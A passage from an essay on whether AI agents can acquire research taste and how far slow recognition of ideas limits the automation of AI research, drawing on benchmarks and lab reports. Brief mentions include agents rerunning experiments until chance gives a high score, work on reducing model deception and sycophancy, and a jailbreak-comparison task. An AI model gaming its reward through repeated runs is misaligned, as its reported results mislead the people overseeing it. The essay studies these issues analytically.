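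Staying close to known work didn't help the agents predict where research was going. Their ideas covered 28.5 percent of the most common keywords in the next year's papers, while human follow-up papers covered 36.5 percent. Some of the language models may have been trained on those later papers, which would make the true gap larger.

Part of the difference in variety could come from writing style, since texts by the same few models may resemble each other even when the ideas differ. The study is also only indirect evidence about what a citation-based reward would do, because none of the agents had one. Still, one result is suggestive because GPT-5.4, the only model whose ideas resembled papers with about as many citations as the human follow-up work, also had the least varied ideas. But this is a single model, and the impact measure is weak. When Tang and Yang checked the measure on human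 papers, its correlation with the papers' actual citations was only 0.155.

A citation reward would probably reduce variety further. Suppose the judge gives one kind of idea a 52 percent chance of winning a comparison and another kind 48 percent. An agent that only maximises its reward will always propose the first kind. Tong and colleagues limit this effect with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Engineers could also reserve some proposals for ideas whose value is uncertain, as Spotify's system does with podcasts, but they would need a judge that outputs its uncertainty. Scientific Judge outputs only a winner.

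## Can expert judgement or a quick test of a proposal stand in for its later value?

Citations take years to accumulate, but an expert can read and score a proposal in about ten minutes, and a small experiment can test many machine learning ideas within days. Both the score and the test result are available early enough to serve as a reward. But experts may share a mistaken view, and an experiment may measure something only weakly related to an idea's eventual importance.

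### How often experts agree

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark TASTE to test whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. They started with 93 human-written proposals for four-month projects in an Anthropic fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

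Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three proposals and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. Guessing would produce a match 50 percent of the time.

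| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. The improvement from 53 to 68 percent comes from holding the discussions and then keeping only the judgements made with strong confidence, 65 of the 353 comparisons. Agreement on the other four fifths was no better than chance.

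Since 68 percent is the highest of several figures, it could be partly luck. If every comparison were a coin toss, one of the six confidence groups would do this well about 2 percent of the time. The comparisons share proposals and researchers, which makes luck somewhat more likely, but the confident judgements probably reflect some real agreement.

The team also analysed recordings of the discussions to find why researchers disagreed. In 37 percent of cases, the cause was a misreading, a confusing text, an ambiguity about the question, or earlier work that one researcher didn't know about. A more careful reader with a good search tool could remove many of these. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment might settle. In 21 percent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty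 and ease, which no experiment can settle. The remaining 19 percent had other causes.

### Why models do badly on TASTE

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that met these conditions, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

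Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the answers 77 percent of the time. In many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. In the 50 pairs where they could compare the answer with one other person's scores for both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 also agreed on 77 percent of papers, but they would have agreed on about 65 percent by chance, and nobody had removed the difficult cases beforehand.

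The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the answers 60 percent of the time. The others scored within the range expected from guessing. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60 percent about half the time, so this score is weak evidence that any model can do the task.

Other results suggest that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48 percent with little reasoning to 60 percent with the most. It scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Reversing the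 order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

The models that scored near chance included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little. But skill at other work evidently doesn't make a model good at predicting these experts' preferences.

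The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't. Baig and colleagues accepted online that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter thought ten minutes per proposal was too short to form a considered opinion, and that the models also had too little chance to think and look things up.

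### Agreement is different from being right

Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals to see which were better. The benchmark's correct answers are experts' preferences, so a perfect score would show only that a model can predict those preferences. A laboratory could still save time by using such a model in place of a colleague's first opinion, but the score would be a poor reason to trust the model's judgement of ideas that experts tend to misjudge.

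If an expert prefers the proposal with the greater later value with probability $p$, a model does so with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose that experts are right 55 percent of the time, a model is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They would agree in only 52 percent of cases, so the model would score close to chance on TASTE even though it is a much better judge than the experts. Training it to agree with them would make its judgement worse.

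There is no evidence that current models are in this position. Some of their errors on TASTE come from the order of the proposals, which has nothing to do with later value. High agreement between experts doesn't prove they are right, because they may have learned the same opinions from the same people. In 1974, for example, several experts could have agreed that Werbos's method was too simple to be interesting.

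### Ratings before and after the work

The obvious way to check expert opinion of a proposal is to carry it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for natural language processing research, 19 written by people and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had rated the AI ideas more highly.

Forty-three researchers chose their preferred topics, and each received a random idea from those topics without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They could change details such as the data set, but not the main method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

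All the scores in the table are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure in the first round of review, but lower on every measure in the second. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' did. Stricter reviewers in the second round could explain a fall in both groups, but would not easily explain why the AI ideas lost nearly 2 points for effectiveness while the human ideas lost almost none.

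The study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better in the end. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews for each project, none of the final differences was significant. The human ideas have a significant lead on everything except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, but the four or five reviews of a project all reflect the same idea and the same person's work.

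The result matters more as evidence about the early ratings. Scores given before execution correlated only weakly with most scores given afterwards, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. An agent rewarded with the early scores would have learned to write more ideas like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but most of the advantage that earned the reward would have disappeared when the ideas were executed. Newer models may write better ideas, but experts who read only the proposals could still overrate them.

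The second set of scores is also a proxy, because reviewers were judging a few months' work and nobody knows what will become of the ideas over ten years. The rule against changing the main method made the comparison fair, but it also meant the study tested each idea as its author first wrote it down. Under the same rule, somebody testing the LSTM of 1997 could not have added the forget gate. The ideas also had to be feasible within three months, which excluded most of those that, judging by past cases, would be slow to succeed.

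Even this limited check is expensive. The researchers earned $20 an hour and a bonus of $600, so an average project cost about $2,700 in pay, not counting computing and reviews. Tong and colleagues trained their idea generator on eight proposals for each of 4,000 papers. Paying people to carry out all 32,000 proposals would cost about $85 million and take 3.3 million hours.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

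An option that takes fewer resources is to train a model to predict how the experiment will turn out. The training labels come from measured results, which is an advantage over predicting expert preferences. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas and their benchmark results from research papers. One pair might describe two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and the model has to predict which succeeds more often.

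General-purpose models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even with a program that looked up related papers. A system trained on past results was right 77 percent of the time. On pairs of methods from natural language processing, it scored 64.4 percent, while human experts scored 48.9 percent. The experts' score suggests that people may have little ability to tell from a description which of two plausible methods will score higher, which may be another reason ratings change so much once someone does the work.

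However, published results are an imperfect guide to which idea is better. The retests of recommender systems, metric learning and optimizers showed that many new methods had beaten older ones only because the inventors had tuned the older ones badly. A model trained on such comparisons could learn to predict which method would get more tuning. Published comparisons also leave out many ideas that failed, since researchers often don't write them up.

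Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested their system for picking the better of two research ideas on unpublished projects, including AI-generated ideas, and it was right 63.6 percent of the time. A laboratory with 100 similar pairs that could test only one idea from each would pick the better one about 64 times, instead of the 50 expected by chance. That would be useful, and the tests would reveal the system's mistakes on the ideas it chose. But if the system's judgements were the only reward for an idea generator, an error rate of more than a third would give the generator many chances to exploit those errors.

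*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models of 8 billion parameters. It draws its pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores, and specifies the benchmark in every question. Specifying the benchmark is sensible because the same method can win on one and lose on another, as the robot control algorithms did when Henderson and colleagues compared them. But it also limits the forecast to success on that benchmark, without assessing whether the benchmark is worth doing well on.

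A proposal can also be checked early against existing literature. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a proposal into its methods, searches for papers that tried something similar, and reports whether those attempts worked. A second part compares the proposal with earlier papers to see what it adds. On 117 ideas from AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology, the system covered more of the points raised by human reviewers than a general research tool from OpenAI did.

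Such a system could have removed the disagreements in TASTE that arose because someone hadn't read the relevant paper. It helps less when an idea has no close precedent. The test also favoured ideas that people already understood, because Moussa and colleagues chose only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed. This excluded any idea that divided its reviewers, as a good but unfamiliar one might.

### Training on completed experiments

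If AI agents can do the programming, engineers can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. One model proposes an idea, another program turns it into code, and the measured result becomes the reward, so a persuasive proposal gets no reward unless the method works.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and other colleagues built such a system for two problems: training a small language model faster, and improving a model's answers through further training after pretraining. They first used a search that kept the ideas with the best results and asked a language model to build on them. Within ten rounds, the search cut the training time in the first problem from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes and raised accuracy in the second from 48.0 to 69.4 percent.

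They also used reinforcement learning to change the model that proposed the ideas. This raised the average result but not the best one, because the model settled on a few simple ideas. Reinforcement learning usually aims to raise average reward, while a laboratory mostly cares about its best discovery. Suppose a safe kind of idea works nine times out of ten and gives an improvement of 1, while a bold kind works one time in twenty and gives an improvement of 10. The safe ideas average 0.9 and the bold ones 0.5, so the model learns to propose safe ones. But a laboratory that tried 100 bold ideas would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding an improvement of 10, which no safe idea would produce.

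The difference between average and best results is a problem with the objective, which engineers can change, for instance by rewarding an agent for the best result in a batch. But this would also increase the reward for getting lucky by repeating the same experiment until it gives a high score, as the models in Owen and Bye's experiment did, so the engineers would have to retest the winning results with new random seeds.

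AI agents can already beat human ideas on problems of this type. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Someone had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again.

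TasteVal measures how well models make those choices between experiments. In its eight scored tasks, the model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI program writes all the code, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

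The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as an average expert. By this measure, the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores, however, kept doubling every 14.6 months. This difference can arise when experiments have diminishing returns, because matching a slightly better score then takes much more compute. Forecasts of how quickly research agents are improving therefore depend heavily on which measure is used.

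### Which ideas a quick test can rank

The agents in these experiments do well on problems with a fixed measure. If the aim is to lower a model's loss, shorten its training or reduce a known failure, engineers can compare two ideas under the same conditions, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Small tests can mislead about large models, but engineers can test a few of the best-scoring ideas on larger models and correct the reward.

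A proposal for a new benchmark can't be judged by whether it raises scores on existing ones. Before the ImageNet contest, a proposal to collect and label a very large set of photographs would not have improved anyone's score on handwritten digits. It would have been valuable because the new test could show differences between methods that older tests couldn't. An agent rewarded only for higher scores on existing benchmarks has no reason to propose a better one, and may lose reward if the new benchmark exposes weaknesses in its methods.

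New problems are harder still, because researchers have to decide what would count as progress before they can measure it. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting when a model is deceptive, which requires some way to tell what the model believes and intends. Engineers can rank detectors on a test with planted lies, but the ranking doesn't show whether the best detector would also catch lies nobody planted, which is part of the original problem.

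Some evidence from political science suggests that choosing research questions is harder for models than answering them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. The comparison covers only one scholar's field, and judging which question is better again depends on someone's taste. Still, the result is consistent with the contrast between TasteVal, where models beat experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem, and TASTE, where they can barely predict which project experts would choose.

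A quick test can be accurate and still give the wrong reward when an idea needs other advances first. A fair test of mixture of experts on tiny networks would have correctly shown a small gain. Retesting such ideas as computers get cheaper helps only if compute was the missing advance. Nobody testing the LSTM in 1997 could have known that it also needed a forget gate.

An agent might be able to learn taste on problems with fast, reliable scores and then apply it to problems without them. Researchers may do something similar when they develop judgement on small projects before choosing larger ones. Baig and colleagues expect AI companies to train models heavily on measurable research tasks, but are unsure how far the resulting taste will carry over to research that is hard to check. They also doubt that improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark transfers easily to others, because models would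 probably be much stronger already if it did. Testing whether taste carries over from measurable tasks would require a trustworthy measure of success on hard-to-check problems. The main candidate at present is expert opinion, but experts agree with each other only some of the time.

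## Does slow recognition limit how far AI can automate AI research?

Nobody yet has a trustworthy way to reward agents for choosing good research directions, but AI might automate most AI research without one. People could keep choosing the directions while agents do the rest, or agents could test so many ideas that choosing well hardly matters.

The answer may also depend on the kind of progress, because slow recognition could make it very hard for agents to find new paradigms but not slow gradual improvement at all. Gradual improvement means a better result on a measure researchers already accept, such as a language model's loss. A new paradigm replaces the method most people use, as deep networks replaced hand-designed features in computer vision, and sometimes replaces the measure too.

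*TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, such as choosing a good problem, from tactical taste, such as designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. An agent can often find out within hours or weeks whether it made a good tactical choice, but it may take years to learn whether the problem was worth choosing.

### Why taste might be the limit

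AI companies train agents mostly on work they can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, so the agents should become very good at carrying out projects. If nobody can tell for years whether a project was worth choosing, training will do much less to improve how agents choose projects. Research would then go no faster than a few experienced people could choose them.

Slow recognition matters here only if the scarce skill is taste, meaning the ability to choose promising experiments. One argument for this is that AI companies have plenty of money and could have hired more engineers if a shortage of programming had been holding them back. Compute for experiments is harder to get, and taste determines how well a company uses it. If one in twenty of a laboratory's large experiments leads to an improvement, raising that to one in ten through better choices has the same effect as doubling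 the compute. *TastyBench* also gives compute efficiency as a reason why taste matters for automation.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that training on work that can be checked quickly will produce a researcher who can find a new paradigm. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that companies were paying for environments where models practiced using a web browser or building a financial spreadsheet. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, so he concluded that the models still couldn't learn on the job as people do. Optimists had told him that this training would produce an automated researcher, which would then discover how to give models that ability. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had occupied people for most of a century.

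### Why it might not be

The hiring argument assumes that AI labour is like extra staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. She compares the effect of current AI to a time warp in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. If she is right, companies could have been short of engineering all along and unable to fix the shortage by hiring.

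A reader who defended the forecast scenario *AI 2027* replied to Patel that agents would only have to speed up the usual process of research, not be better than people at choosing. If continual learning (learning on the job) were 5 to 15 years away at the ordinary pace, agents that did nearly all the programming and were fairly good at analysing experiments might cut that to 1 to 3 years.

That is roughly a fivefold speed-up, and it would have to apply to everything the process depends on. Suppose the remaining 12 years consisted of 8 years of work and 4 years of waiting for bigger computers. A fivefold speed-up of the work alone would still leave 5.6 years.

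Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, so progress may need few ideas of the kind that take decades to recognise. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher who tested models on a real project is also fairly unconcerned about their taste in research ideas. The models had trouble downloading another model, debugging their own code and judging images. They also hadn't come up with simple, neat ideas like the one behind the project, but the researcher thought this might not matter much for automated research as a whole.

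The comparison with people also weakens the case for a limit. A researcher whose ideas take twenty years to be proven sees only one or two rounds of final results in a career, so human taste must come mostly from short projects, reading and other people's opinions. Models can learn from all three. Taste can therefore develop without many ten-year outcomes, though this doesn't show that models will learn as well as people do from so little evidence, an ability Patel thinks they lack.

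It is also unclear how much taste people have. Experts who compared proposals for TASTE, Baig and colleagues' benchmark, agreed with each other about half the time before uncertain cases were filtered out. A few people may choose much better than the rest, but if most experienced researchers choose only slightly better than chance, an agent with poor taste would do almost as well.

### How quickly a laboratory finds out

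A field may take ten years to accept an idea, but a company only needs to know whether the idea helps its own model. Most of the delays described earlier had two parts, the wait for a convincing demonstration and then the wait for other people to adopt the idea. A company that runs the demonstration itself can skip most of the second wait, but in the slow cases the first was usually longer. If the idea needs bigger computers or a missing component, the company has to wait for those too.

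Quick feedback on a whole model also doesn't show which changes improved it. Suppose a company makes 40 changes to its training recipe and the new model is better. One good change may have made up for several bad ones. The company can test the changes separately on smaller models, but small tests undervalue ideas whose gains grow with compute.

Many cheap trials can make up for poor selection if the trials are accurate on average. In the earlier invented example, a test of 1,000 ideas passed 8 of the 10 good ones and about 50 bad ones. Testing those that passed in an independent second trial with the same error rates would leave about 6 good ideas and 2 or 3 bad ones. If an expert chose the ideas to test and one in twenty was good, the same two trials would find about 6 good ideas starting from 200 ideas instead of 1,000.

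In this example, taste cuts the number of first trials to a fifth. At $1,000 a trial, the agent without taste spends about $1 million instead of $200,000, and a large company would hardly notice the extra $800,000. At $1 million a trial, it spends about $1 billion instead of $200 million. Running more trials can therefore replace taste for small experiments, but hardly for full-scale training runs.

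The second trial removes bad ideas that passed the first by luck, but no number of small trials will reveal a method that does well only at full scale.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how people and models carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

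The scale runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The share of work that AI led rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

These figures mostly concern execution. A task still counts as AI-led when a person gives the high-level instruction, and that person may have chosen the direction. Even if the figure at this level were 100 percent, people could still be making every strategic choice. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own model, though the company plans to bring in outside evaluators.

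*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as earlier ones. If choosing research directions is among the last few percent of tasks to be automated, automation could rise steeply for another year and then level off.

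### Faster progress with people still choosing

The most thorough outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

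METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So progress appears to have roughly doubled while people still did much of the work of choosing what to try. If AI lets experienced researchers test their ideas faster, their taste can guide more experiments, whether or not the AI can judge which ideas are worth testing.

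Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which suggests that taste isn't an immediate limit. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

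Choosing a direction could still become the limit later, because it takes up a larger share of the time as other work gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 10 to choose the direction, 60 to program and analyse, and 30 to wait for experiments to run. If agents do the 60 days of work in 6, the project takes 46 days, and choosing's share rises from 10 percent to 22 percent. Even if programming and analysis were instant, the project would take 40 days. In this example, waiting for experiments is a bigger limit than choosing, and more compute could shorten the wait even if nobody got better at choosing.

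### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

At the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This includes help with designing networks, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Kavukcuoglu also credited it with a faster launch schedule but didn't claim that the process runs by itself.

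Both accounts could be true. If each further improvement takes more work than the last, a company needs ever more labour to keep progress steady, and AI could supply much of that labour without making progress faster. Conditions may also have changed between October and late November. Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks during that period, though this is weak evidence of faster research because they all belong to one model family.

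Neither account shows that AI was choosing Google's research directions. The tasks Faisal lists are mostly execution, apart from designing networks, which can mean anything from adjusting a layer to inventing a replacement for the Transformer. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's visit produced better evidence, but it covered only one company, which controlled what METR could publish.

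### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested tactical taste directly. According to saanyaojha in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, the company picked 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had gone somewhat off course. It showed Claude models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model then compared their answers with what the person had chosen. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's answer better than the person's 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

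Anthropic chose moments when a person had made a poor choice, so the 64 percent doesn't mean that the model had better judgement than researchers in general. An average colleague might also have chosen better more than half the time. The improvement between the two models is more informative because both were tested on the same moments, although the judge may have preferred the newer model's style.

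The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* points out that research consists largely of such decisions. But a model that chooses better next steps could still produce a well-run project on an unimportant question. The test started after a person had chosen the project, so it can't show whether the model would have chosen a better one.

Other evidence suggests that choosing ideas may not yet be the main problem. Owen and Bye's agents failed to match a training technique that people had invented. Owen and Bye then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper describing the technique, and gave an older model the paper's full text. None of these models matched the original result. They didn't have to discover the idea, so poor execution must explain at least part of the gap.

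One of the newer models, Fable 5.1, had the right idea and started to implement the published method, but abandoned it, apparently because several experiments gave negative results. This shows how poor execution can also damage taste. An agent that implements good ideas badly will see them fail, and training on those results will teach it to avoid them. Better execution would therefore improve the feedback an agent gets on its choice of ideas, as well as the results of individual projects.

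### What mathematics shows

Mathematics shows what AI research might look like if agents could check every result immediately. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a whole year. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

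Another wave of results came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. About nine in ten attempts failed, so if failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result.

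This is a good example of how running many trials makes selection less important. There was no need to predict which problems the model could solve, because little was lost when an attempt failed, and a proof can be checked. A full proof in the computer language Lean accompanied 42 percent of the results. Machine learning experiments take more compute and give noisier results. At the 3,000 GPU-hours that Owen and Bye gave each agent, 4,000 attempts would take 12 million GPU-hours, and someone would still have to retest the apparent successes.

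The results also weaken the claim that training on quickly checked work teaches only routine skills. A long proof requires many choices about which intermediate results to try, and the final check may come only after all of them. Models evidently learned to make such choices well enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Counterexamples made up only 21 percent of the OpenAI results, so the models were not just good at finding those. Patel wrote his essay before these results, so anyone making his argument now needs to explain why skill at hard mathematics won't carry over to finding new learning methods.

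This may be because mathematicians had already chosen the problems, and djbinder's ranking depends on what they thought worth writing about. The results therefore show that models can find new ideas for reaching a goal, but not that they can choose goals that people will still care about in twenty years.

With a proof checker, researchers can learn without delay whether a result is true, but they still have to wait to learn whether it is important. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to make further discoveries, some with practical value. To reward a model for that value, OpenAI would have to wait for those discoveries or predict them, as it would with an idea in machine learning.

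### Gradual improvement and new paradigms

The evidence that slow recognition does not limit automation is strongest for gradual improvement. Laboratories can measure gradual improvement within weeks, agents can learn from the results, and Anthropic appears to have sped it up. People can also keep supplying the occasional new direction. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate of about 2. Though this is a single forecast, it suggests that the obstacles to faster gradual progress were smaller than some well-informed people thought.

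New paradigms are harder to judge because some of them give quick rewards and others don't. An agent that found the Transformer or residual networks could have earned a reward immediately, but in 1997 the only evidence for the LSTM was its results on artificial problems. An agent trained on short-term results might well invent something like the Transformer but abandon something like the LSTM after its first disappointing test on real data.

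Patel expects continual learning to arrive more like the Transformer's successors than like the LSTM. He thinks a company will make initial progress, competitors will copy it, and human-level ability will follow after another 5 to 10 years of improvements. If the first version already makes models somewhat more useful, developers can reward agents for each later improvement, and nobody needs to recognise the idea decades in advance. Patel's forecast therefore depends less on rare taste than his doubts about automated researchers suggest. But a person or an agent still has to find the first version, and the forecast would be wrong if every early version made models worse.

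Failure to find a new paradigm could also go unnoticed for years. If a company in 1995 had had agents that improved support vector machines ten times as fast as people could, its error rates on handwritten digits would have fallen month after month, and it would have had good reason to call its automation a success. It couldn't have learned from its measurements that deep networks were a better long-term direction. A researcher with excellent taste couldn't have proved this on 1995 computers either, but could have kept a few people working on deep networks until faster computers arrived.
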